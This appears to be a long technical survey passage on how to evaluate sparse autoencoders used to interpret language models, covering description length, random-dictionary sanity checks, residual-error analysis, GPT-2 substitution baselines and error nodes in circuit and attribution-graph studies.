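*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes choosing SAEs by description length, the number of bits needed to communicate activations using the SAE. This measure penalizes width because each active latent takes more bits to identify in a wider SAE. Identifying one latent out of 16,384 takes 14 bits, and identifying one out of a million takes about 20. If we ignore the bits for the latents' strengths, an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 50 needs 700 bits per token. An SAE with a million latents would need an L0 of 35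 to match it.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. An SAE trained only for sparsity can memorise whole digits and use a single latent per image. At the other extreme, an SAE can build each digit from many tiny fragments. The shortest description came from latents for substantial line segments, which are also the easiest parts for a person to recognise.

BIC has a similar basis. For large samples, half of BIC is approximately the length of a message that contains a model's coefficients and its errors, so BIC can trade a larger error against fewer terms. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the SAE version requires all the candidates to have nearly the same reconstruction error, so it can't select an L0 for a given width. A short description also doesn't prove that the latents match the network's features, because mixed latents might compress the activations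 just as well.

### What a good reconstruction proves

An SAE may fail to recover the true features even with the correct width and L0. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

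When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features. Those three account for about 0.1% of the variance, so almost all of BatchTopK's reconstruction came from latents that matched none of the true features. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, perhaps because its strict limit on the number of active latents for every token leaves fewer alternative solutions.

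In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The most common 9% of features account for only about 59% of the variance in this setup, so those three must have partly reconstructed the remaining features using latents that didn't match them.

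A calculation shows why this is possible. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.33 with it. Subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes about 11% of its squared length. Repeating this 20 times would leave about a tenth of the original squared length, even though the directions are unrelated to how the vector was generated. An SAE's encoder searches less effectively than this, but its dictionary offers many ways to approximate the same activation.

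Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEs recovered every feature at the right L0, but their 50 features were perpendicular and fitted easily into 100 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many features as dimensions. Choosing the right L0 seems necessary in both cases but sufficient only in the easier case.

For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three baselines that could learn less:

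- In the frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine which inputs activate each latent, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probing score is the accuracy of classifying text from a single latent, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can change the model's answer about one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing its answers about others.

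| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model also described the soft-frozen latents almost as accurately (0.88) as the trained ones (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures aren't enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

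The reconstruction results support this less clearly than the other results do. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, but did significantly better in only 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The soft-frozen SAE in the table leaves 45% more variance in the residual than the trained SAE, and the frozen decoder leaves almost three times as much as the trained SAE.

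The soft-frozen baseline is also not fully random, because its directions have considerable room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that starting point. With a stricter limit of 0.95, it can reach only about 0.31. Under the stricter limit, variance explained fell to 0.69 but the editing score was still 0.68, so the baseline's success can't come entirely from its directions' freedom to move.

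If an SAE approximates a missing feature with unrelated latents, most of that feature's contribution is in the reconstruction, so finding no trace of the feature in the residual is weak evidence that the dictionary contains it. Residual tests find only what the dictionary fails to reconstruct, which may be a small part of what it fails to represent correctly.

The baselines would be useful controls. If Engels and colleagues' regression gave a similar R² for a frozen decoder and a trained SAE, that R² would be weak evidence about the features that training had missed.

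### Held-out text and new domains

SAEs usually train on hundreds of millions of tokens, so held-out tokens from the same source are an easy test. Using a different source may change the results little if the text is similar. Zaher and colleagues measured the errors of Gemma Scope SAEs on web pages and on Wikipedia articles, and the errors varied from layer to layer in much the same way on both.

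Their own analysis shows how much the choice of held-out data matters. Among the curves that predicted results from layer depth alone, the more flexible ones matched the layers used in the fit more closely but did worse on whole blocks of layers left out of it. Testing an SAE on tokens whose neighbours are in the training data could hide a similar failure.

An average over mixed text can also hide a failure on one kind of text. If code makes up 1% of the validation text and has an FVU of 0.60, while everything else has an FVU of 0.25, the overall FVU is about 0.254 (assuming equal variance). Researchers need to report FVU separately for each kind of text.

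SAEs also struggle with new combinations of familiar features. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data in which some pairs of features never occurred together, then tested them on those pairs. The SAEs often failed to identify which features were present. A slower search that solved for the latents separately on each input still fell short with the SAEs' dictionary, but was nearly perfect with the true one. The learned directions were therefore the main problem. This agrees with the Gemma results, where a better search barely reduced the residual.

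### When a missing feature can stay in the residual

Dorrell's theory also covers which features an optimal dictionary can leave out. Training can reduce the error from a missing feature by changing when an existing latent is active, but the L1 penalty may make that change too expensive. For the missing feature to stay in the residual, every latent must satisfy

λ × min(s) / σ² ≤ −cos θ ≤ λ × max(s) / σ²

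Here s is the missing feature's strength minus its average, σ² is the variance of that strength, and θ is the angle between the feature's direction and the latent's. The minimum and maximum are over the tokens where the latent is inactive.

Suppose the missing feature is present on 10% of tokens with a strength of 5, and λ is 0.5. Then s is either −0.5 or 4.5, and σ² is 2.25. If both values occur while the latent is inactive, the feature can stay in the residual as long as its cosine similarity with the latent, cos θ, is at most 0.11. For a feature present on only one token in 10,000, the limit is 0.10, so rarity makes little difference.

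Whether the feature ever appears without the latent matters much more. If the dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the labrador feature is never present while the dog latent is inactive. On tokens where the dog latent is inactive, s is always −0.5, so the range shrinks to a single point, which the feature could match only by coincidence. Dorrell concludes that training would pull the labrador direction into the dog latent, even if the two directions were perpendicular. A residual test could miss such a feature because part of it would be in a latent with a different label.

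The condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary. It also assumes a perfect encoder and an L1 penalty, so it doesn't apply directly to TopK or JumpReLU SAEs. It concerns only changes to existing latents, and a new latent might still capture the feature.

Dorrell tested the theory on an SAE trained on web text for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. A companion condition implies that no latent should be active only when another one is. Among 3,700 latents, or about 14 million ordered pairs, Dorrell found no violations on text from the training source or on English Wikipedia, but found some on French and German Wikipedia and on code.

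In one pair, the first latent responded to stray spaces in ordinary prose and to indentation in code. It was active whenever the second latent responded to nested indentation, though on web text the second had responded to islands and beaches. The clearest violations of the residual condition also came from code and involved latents for whitespace. They indicate structure in the residual that the SAE could have captured if it had been trained on code.

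Checking the conditions therefore takes little compute and can reveal a mismatch between a dictionary and new text. But meeting them on the training source shows only that training has adapted the dictionary to that source, not that the latents match the network's features.

### An SAE for medical text

If a broad SAE does poorly on specialised text, one remedy is to train an SAE on that text, much as SAEs are fine-tuned on chat data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* tested this by training JumpReLU SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B on about 195,000 clinical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens). At similar widths and L0, the medical SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs and better preserved the model's predictions.

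The medical SAEs also learned different latents, including ones for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and hair cells in the ear. Several of the Gemma Scope latents chosen for comparison responded to common words such as "often" and "get". A broad SAE uses much of its limited dictionary for patterns that are frequent in all kinds of text, so an SAE of the same size trained on a narrow field can cover that field in more detail.

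Some of the improvement may have come from the text's format. About 183,000 of the examples were multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and the researchers converted all the data to one layout. An SAE trained on clinical notes or medical conversations might gain less.

The medical SAEs left a smaller residual, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. *Resurrecting the Salmon* interprets this as evidence that the SAEs had captured most of the linear features.

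The superposition example from the Gemma 2 experiments suggests a simpler explanation. In that example, ordinary missing features were the only source of error, and the share of the residual that a linear map could predict equaled the total FVU. Reducing the FVU from 0.30 to 0.15 would cut that share from 30% to 15% without changing the kind of structure left over. We would therefore expect a better dictionary to leave a larger nonlinear share, even if the residual contains only ordinary features that the SAE has not learned.

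## GPT-2: whether the residual changes what the model says

A residual can have a lot of structure and still not affect the output, because later layers may not use it. Patching can show whether the residual affects the output, but the size of the effect means little by itself, since almost any change to an activation has some effect. Researchers also need to compare it with the effect of a different, equally large change to the activation.

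### Reconstructions compared with random vectors

In 2024, Wes Gurnee ran about 2 million tokens of text through GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, and replaced every activation at one layer with its reconstruction from a public SAE. As a baseline, Gurnee moved each original activation the same distance in a random direction. If the residual were noise spread evenly over all directions, the two changes should have had similar effects.

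In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the baseline did, measured by KL divergence. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

In the residual stream, the excess must come from the direction of the SAE reconstructions, not their length. Reconstructions tend to be too short, so Gurnee tested whether this shrinkage was the cause. Changing each activation's length to match its reconstruction, while keeping its direction, produced almost no KL divergence. Restoring the reconstructions to their proper length didn't reduce their effect either.

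Correlated errors across tokens can't explain most of the excess. An SAE may make similar errors at neighbouring tokens, and these could add up when attention combines them, while independent random errors would partly cancel. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation at the 32nd token only. The divergence was smaller, but the reconstruction still had more than twice the effect of a random vector on the prediction at that token. The same was true at the next token for every layer except the last.

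The damage varies much more between tokens than the averages show. For several tokens, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random vectors at the same distance from the original activation. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector, and many others did far more. Tokens with a large excess of damage at one layer tended to have one at other layers. Rare tokens were no more likely to have a large excess than common tokens.

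### Why random directions are a weak baseline

The main objection, which Gurnee also raised, is that a model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Much of a random vector's length lies in directions that later layers hardly use.

Suppose that activations have two dimensions, and that moving one by (d₁, d₂) produces a KL divergence of

0.10d₁² + 0.01d₂²

Suppose also that activations have a standard deviation of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. An SAE leaves a residual of (0.95, 0.32), which has length 1, and removing it gives a divergence of 0.091. A random vector of length 1 has, on average, half of its squared length on each axis, so its average divergence is 0.055. By this baseline, the residual looks 1.7 times as harmful as expected.

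Another option is to use the difference between two real activations, scaled to length 1. If activations are Gaussian, on average 90% of this vector's squared length lies along the first axis, and the average divergence is 0.091. The excess then disappears, although the residual and its effect are unchanged.

This mistake can at most double the apparent harm in two dimensions, but it can inflate it further in 768. If the output depended equally on 256 directions and not at all on the others, a residual confined to those 256 would look three times as harmful as a random vector.

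In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) found that moving a GPT-2 activation in a random direction, drawn evenly from the whole space, had much less effect than moving it in a direction based on random activations with a realistic mean and covariance. Moving it towards another real activation had more effect still.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, later identified a flaw in those comparisons. The direction from x to another activation y is y − x, so moving along it also removes part of x. Removing part of x seems to do more damage than adding something unrelated. They therefore used differences between two activations from other texts as directions instead. Differences between real activations then had almost the same effect as differences between random activations with the same covariance.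 Heimersheim added a note to the earlier report expressing less confidence in its result on directions.

Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's experiment and confirmed that reconstructions do much more damage than evenly spread random vectors. Most of the excess disappeared when they compared the reconstructions with their new baselines instead. At layer 6, the damage matched almost exactly for SAEs with a range of L0 values. The match varied considerably at other layers, and they did not explain why.

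Gurnee's measurements are therefore still valid. They show that the residual lies disproportionately in directions that affect the output, so it isn't evenly spread noise. Changing the comparison also doesn't change how much the errors damage the model's predictions. But the measurements don't show that SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size.

The better baseline also can't show what the residual contains. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is also a sum of features, so a residual made of missing features might well have the same effect as that difference. Noise with the same covariance as the activations might too, because GPT-2's average response to such noise was nearly the same as its average response to the differences. Lee and Heimersheim compared averages, so their result doesn't show whether the worst individual reconstructions in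 Gurnee's data are also unremarkable.

The effect of a residual is also far from proportional to its length. Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus around real activations, where small changes hardly affect the output. In one test, the output barely changed until they had rotated the activation by about 40 degrees. A follow-up, *Activation Plateaus* (2025), traced this to the MLP sublayers, since the plateaus vanished when the researchers held the MLP outputs fixed. Extrapolating from a smaller change could therefore badly underestimate a residual's effect, so a baseline must match the residual's length.

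Reconstructed activations may not have these plateaus. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no plateaus in artificial activations made by combining SAE latents with realistic statistics. These combinations therefore lacked some property of real activations that affects the model's computation.

### Training SAEs to preserve outputs

If some directions don't affect later layers, an SAE trained only to reconstruct activations may waste latents on them. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replaced the reconstruction error in the training loss with the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and patched models. A second version also penalised differences between the two models' activations at later layers.

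They compared three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that preserved the model's predictions about equally well:

| What training preserves | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Outputs | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Outputs and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At equal L0, both output-trained versions raised the cross-entropy less than 45% as much as the ordinary SAE did. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the ordinary SAE more data or a wider dictionary did not close the gap in cross-entropy.

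The version trained only on outputs had two other problems. Its reconstructions differed much more from the original activations, at layer 6 and at every later layer. The patched model may therefore have reached similar predictions by a different computation, in which case the latents would be a poor guide to the original computation. Training again from a different random start also produced quite different latents. Adding the penalty on later activations largely fixed both problems.

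Output training changes the direction of the residual as well as its size. Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along the residuals of output-trained SAEs and found that the model's output changed little up to a distance of about 50, after which the divergence rose sharply. Two real activations at that layer are typically about 82 apart. The errors of these SAEs seem to lie in directions where even quite large changes have little effect on GPT-2's output.

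Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on activations as usual, then used a combined output and activation loss for only the last 25 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, this removed 20 to 50% of the extra cross-entropy. It took about half the time of full output training and matched or beat it at most sparsity levels, but did worse with only 20 active latents.

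Much of the damage seems to have a simple cause, since a rank-2 adjustment to the SAE's weights gave more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning all of them. Adding small correction modules after the SAE also helped, but hardly improved an SAE that Karvonen had already fine-tuned, so the two methods were probably correcting the same errors.

Preserving outputs did not reliably improve the latents. After fine-tuning, ReLU SAEs were better for classifying text from a few latents, but worse for removing an unwanted correlation from a classifier. TopK SAEs changed less, and their changes were less consistent. SAEs trained from the start to preserve outputs scored notably lower on several tests, despite similar cross-entropy.

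Another drawback of output training is that it can miss rare behaviour, because it measures importance by the effect on next-token predictions in its training text. If a state affects the output only after a trigger that is absent from that text, the SAE can leave the state in the residual without increasing the training loss.

### Does explained variance predict preserved behaviour?

Across models, the answer appears to be no. Delisle and Tan's comparison of SAEs, which showed how massive activations distort FVU, also measured the damage to each model's predictions. All of these SAEs used 64 active latents at a middle layer:

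| Model | FVU | FVU outside the dominant direction | Increase in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Pythia-70M | 2.04% | 11.3% | 0.176 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

The SAE for Gemma 2 9B has an FVU about 180 times that of the SAE for Qwen, but it increases cross-entropy less. Correcting the FVU for the dominant direction doesn't make it a much better predictor of that increase. Across the nine models for which Delisle and Tan measured both versions, the rank correlation with the increase in cross-entropy is about −0.08 for the ordinary FVU and 0.15 for the corrected one.

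Within a single model, the two measures agree better. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on activations with the dominant direction removed, then added that direction back exactly. This reduced both the corrected FVU and the damage in all nine models. In Qwen, the corrected FVU fell by 34% and the damage by 44%.

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, one individual's research log from February 2026, describes a similar mismatch on a smaller scale. With 8 active latents, explained variance at a middle layer rose from 81% in Pythia-70M to 96% in Pythia-410M. But patching in the reconstructions raised the smaller model's cross-entropy by 66% and the larger model's by 77%. The squared error was 3.7 times as large in the larger model, but explained variance still rose because the activations' variance was 18 times as large.

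The log's evidence that larger models suffer more damage is weak. The confidence intervals overlapped, and later updates showed that the SAEs needed more training. With 32 active latents and ten times as much training data, the increases fell to 10% for the smaller model and 8% for the larger one, so the smaller model now had the larger increase.

The log also includes a simple reason why explained variance and damage can differ. For a small residual e = x − x̂, replacing x with x̂ changes the loss by approximately −g·e, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. FVU depends only on the length of e, while the change in loss also depends on the direction of e relative to g.

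The effect also depends on the layer. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) patched SAE reconstructions into Llama 3 8B, and the most likely next token stayed the same less than 1% of the time at layer 4 and 67% of the time at layer 30. This was partly because later layers amplified errors from early layers much more than errors from late ones. Both percentages are probably too low, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the 64 strongest latents in every SAE instead of following the rule each SAE was trained with.

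This pattern is not universal, as GPT-2 small showed much less difference between layers in the same study. In diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens, *DLM-Scope* (2026) found that SAEs with too few active latents did more damage in deeper layers. The type of activation may also matter. For Qwen3 models, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on MLP outputs preserved performance better than those trained on attention outputs. This is compatible with Gurnee's smaller excess for attention, because Gurnee compared each reconstruction with a random change of the same size, not with another sublayer.

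Measures of preserved behaviour can disagree. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the patched model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the first token is correct. The cross-entropy is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.42. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a more extreme case. With 64 active latents, its KL divergence was about 4.5 times that of a TopK SAE, yet the patched model predicted the text better than the original did. The paper presents this as a benefit of discarding information irrelevant to prediction. For someone trying to understand the original model, it is a change in behaviour that would count as an improvement if judged by cross-entropy alone.

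A low average divergence can also hide worse performance on a particular task. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small with nearly equal reconstruction error and sparsity. One SAE in each pair was trained with an extra loss term to preserve what linear models could extract from the activations. In all three pairs, this SAE had a KL divergence 1 to 3% lower than the other on ordinary web text. But it was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate on a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence, such as "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

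### Baselines for a substitution test

A substitution test needs several baselines because each one rules out a different explanation. Work by Gurnee and by Lee and Heimersheim used the first three baselines in this table. The next two would test whether the model uses the residual's specific content. The last comes from the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained with nearly random dictionaries.

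| Replacement for x | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| x, rescaled to the length of x̂ | Whether shrinkage explains the effect |
| x plus an evenly spread random vector as long as e | Whether distance alone explains it |
| x plus the difference between two unrelated activations, rescaled to the length of e | Whether the model's greater sensitivity in some directions explains it |
| x minus another token's residual, rescaled to the length of e | Whether this token's residual matters more than a typical one |
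| x + e | Whether removing the residual does more damage than doubling it |
| The reconstruction from an SAE with a nearly random dictionary | Whether a well-trained dictionary preserves behaviour better |

The fourth baseline is stricter than the third because it uses the SAE's own errors. A residual from another token lies in the same general directions but has the wrong content for the current text. If removing the correct residual does more damage than this baseline, the model probably relies on something in it specific to that text.

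The last baseline is a check against overinterpreting a good score. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs whose dictionaries stayed close to random directions did as well as fully trained ReLU SAEs on cross-entropy and KL divergence, and sometimes better.

Researchers should make each substitution both at single tokens and throughout the text. They should report the average and also rank tokens by their excess over the baseline, because a large effect at one token in 10,000 might barely change the average.

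## Grammar circuits and attribution graphs: the residual as a cause

Replacing activations with reconstructions shows how much the residual affects a model's predictions in general. Researchers use circuit studies to find which parts of the network produce one particular behaviour, such as choosing "is" or "are". The residual may contribute to that behaviour, so researchers who build circuits from SAE latents usually keep it in the circuit as an error node, a single unlabelled cause alongside the latents.

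### How an error node enters a circuit

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) treats every latent and every residual as a separate node in the network's computation. The latents and the residual add up to exactly x, so running this expanded network unchanged gives the same output as the original model.

This match is not evidence that the latents explain anything. An SAE that always returned x̂ = 0 would have e = x, and its graph would also reproduce the model perfectly, with every effect passing through error nodes. A more useful measure is how much of the behaviour depends on the error nodes.

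To answer it, Marks and colleagues take two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a metric m, such as log P(are) − log P(is). The indirect effect of a node is the change in m when we run the first prompt but give that node its value from the second:

IE(a) = m(first prompt, with a from the second prompt) − m(first prompt)

This takes a separate run for every node. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, using the gradient at the first prompt:

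IE(a) ≈ ∂m/∂a × (a from the second prompt − a from the first)

An error node is a vector, so the product is a dot product. Integrated gradients, a slower method, averages the gradient over several points between the two values.

Suppose a model has one latent a and a residual with a single coordinate e, and m = 3a + 4 × max(0, e) − 3:

| Prompt | a | e | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The teacher" | 0 | −0.5 | −3 |
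| "The teachers" | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The indirect effect is 3 for the latent and 4 for the error node. Attribution patching gives the correct value for the latent but 0 for the error node, because max(0, e) is flat at −0.5. Integrated gradients with ten points gives 4.2 for the error node. In real models, Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate for most latents and error nodes but underestimated effects in the earliest layers.

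A circuit is a subset of these nodes. By the definition in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), it is faithful if we can remove everything outside it without changing the model's behaviour on the task. Marks and colleagues measure this as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the full model's score, m(C) is the score when every node outside circuit C is fixed at its average over the dataset, and m(∅) is the score when all nodes are. If the dataset contains only the two prompts above, the averages are 0.5 for a and 0.25 for e. On "The teachers", m(∅) is −0.5 and a circuit with only the latent scores 1, so its faithfulness is 1.5/4.5, or 0.33. The other two thirds of the behaviour comes from the error node.

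### What happens without the error nodes

Marks and colleagues built circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. In the harder sentences, another noun comes between the subject and its verb. For instance, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should choose "does" because the subject, "athlete", is singular.

About 100 nodes explained most of Pythia's performance, and about 500 explained most of Gemma's. With individual neurons as nodes, explaining half took about 1,500 nodes for Pythia and about 50,000 for Gemma. This comparison favours the SAEs, because an error node in Gemma's residual stream holds a whole vector but counts as one node, and neuron circuits have no error nodes.

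Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted both models, and adding more latents didn't restore full performance. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes did less damage.

The difference is unsurprising because a sublayer only adds to the residual stream, so an error in its output affects one contribution, whereas a residual-stream reconstruction replaces everything the next layer receives. Losses can also build up across layers. If each of Gemma's 26 layers had an SAE that shrank a signal by 5%, and nothing restored it, only 26% of the signal would reach the end.

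In the opposite test, Marks and colleagues kept every error node but removed a few of the most important latents, and the models could no longer do the task. The error nodes therefore don't produce the answer independently of the latents, and the models seem to need both for this behaviour.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Marks and colleagues reported that the residuals of their Pythia SAEs made up 1 to 15% of the activations' variance. They noticed that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built from better SAEs, and suggested using this share to measure SAE quality. Unlike FVU, it would reflect only the part of the residual that affects the behaviour under study.

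### A closer look at Gemma's error nodes

In 2025, a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, studied what these error nodes do in Gemma 2 2B. They used sentences with a relative clause, such as "The girls that the assistants hate", and focused on error nodes in the residual stream.

They first found a problem with their faithfulness scores, which they calculated for each prompt and then averaged. When the model barely prefers one verb to the other, the denominator can be close to zero. If m is 0 for the empty circuit, 0.1 for the full model and 0.5 for the circuit, faithfulness is 5. The team therefore kept only prompts on which the model scored the correct verb more than 4 above the wrong one, which makes the correct verb at least 55 times as likely. This left 16,433 of 50,538 prompts.

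On the remaining prompts, the faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the others. Marks and colleagues' formula averages m before dividing, so near-zero denominators on single prompts affect it less, but it would also hide this split.

In the published Gemma circuit, the most important error nodes were at the last token before the verb, and they connected mainly to each other from layer to layer. A latent for plural subjects then appeared at layer 18. The team guessed that the network builds this feature in steps over several layers, and that the SAEs detect it only once it is complete. Until then, its parts would be in the residual. Researchers at Anthropic call this cross-layer superposition.

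To test the idea, the team fixed the error nodes at their average values and then restored selected latents to the values they had in the undamaged model:

| Intervention | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Remove the last token's error nodes, except in the final two layers | 0.13 |
| The same, but restore about 25 latents at layers 18 and 19 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Remove only the error nodes in layers 11 to 18 | about 0.3 |

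Restoring the plural-subject latent alone was not enough, and restoring latents from layers 16 and 17 made little difference.

The team's hypothesis would have been wrong if restoring the latents had done nothing, but the recovery supports it only weakly, because the restored latents already encode whether the subject is singular or plural. Restoring them would repair almost any damage that had stopped earlier layers from computing this. The experiment shows that most of the error nodes' effect on the verb passes through a small group of latents, but it doesn't show what the error nodes contain. A useful control would be to do equal damage with random vectors and restore the same latents.

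Setting the residuals to zero instead of their average gave conflicting results. Over short runs of layers, zeros did more damage, which suggests that part of the residual's useful content is the same for every sentence in the task. But when the team removed nearly all the error nodes, the model was easier to repair after setting them to zero than after setting them to their average. Restoring 100 latents then brought faithfulness back to 1.0. Later layers can also compensate for missing parts, so removing a few error nodes at a time may understate how much the model normally uses them.

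### Rival explanations

The residual might instead contain complete features that the SAEs failed to learn and that later latents depend on. The team doubted this because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have had to miss the same features, even though subject–verb agreement is very common in text. However, the residual stream carries features from layer to layer, so successive SAEs are likely to miss the same ones. This carryover would also explain the strong connections between successive error nodes. A weak feature spread over several dimensions would be especially easy to miss at every layer, since capturing it would use several latents and barely reduce the error.

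Another possibility, though it seems unlikely, is that the network learned a cruder mechanism early in training and kept it as a backup to the one that the latents describe. Removing the error nodes destroyed most of the performance, and removing a backup would probably have a smaller effect.

The error nodes must carry some information about the subject, because inserting those from a sentence with a plural subject makes the plural verb more likely. But part of the damage from removing them could still come from giving the later layers activations unlike any they normally receive, regardless of what information the error nodes carry.

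A reader of the study proposed splitting the residual into linear and nonlinear error and restoring each part separately. The reader argued that unusual activations would be the likely cause if only the nonlinear error mattered, while weak features spread over several dimensions would be more plausible if the linear error mattered. The team had not run this check when they published. It also wouldn't fully settle the question, because the split doesn't cleanly separate missing features from distortion.

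A more direct test would replace each residual with one from another sentence. If the model recovers when the other sentence's subject has the same number (singular or plural), but not when it has a different number, the model needs the residual's information about number. If it recovers equally well in both cases, it probably needs only a realistic activation. Repeating the test separately with the linear and nonlinear parts of the residual would show where the information is.

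The team also considered whether residuals store logical combinations of properties, such as whether a sentence has exactly one of two properties. Linear probes detected these combinations more accurately from the residual than from the reconstruction. But they also detected simple properties more accurately from the residual than from the full activation, which is suspicious because the activation includes the residual. With a better training method, the probes were more accurate on the full activation than on the residual.

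### Attribution graphs

If the network computes some features over several layers, a cross-layer transcoder may describe them better than separate SAEs, because each of its latents can contribute to all the later MLP outputs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained such transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million latents and an error of about 21.7%.

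Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes two ways of using a cross-layer transcoder. A full replacement model replaces every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction. For the small model, the full replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a set of prompts. Agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher, because Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident. A local replacement model applies to one prompt and adds the reconstruction errors back, so it reproduces the original output exactly.

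An attribution graph describes the local model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the possible outputs. Each edge is the direct effect of one node on another, and the edges into a latent add up to the input that determines its strength. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones because they are fixed quantities, so a researcher who traces a cause back to an error node cannot trace it any further. Marks and colleagues' error nodes, by contrast, depend on earlier nodes.

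Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. To compute them, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edge weights and scale each node's incoming weights to add up to 1. Completeness is the share of a node's incoming weight that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output. Replacement is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes.

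Suppose a token influences one latent, which influences a second, which influences the output, and every node after the token gets 20% of its input from an error node. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51. Longer chains therefore lower the replacement score even when each step looks well explained.

For one of their example prompts, the scores were:

| Transcoder with 10 million latents | Completeness | Replacement |
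|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The cross-layer graph explains individual steps only slightly better than the per-layer graph, so most of its advantage probably comes from shorter paths. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with one transcoder per layer. Raising each graph's completeness score to the power of its average path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores.

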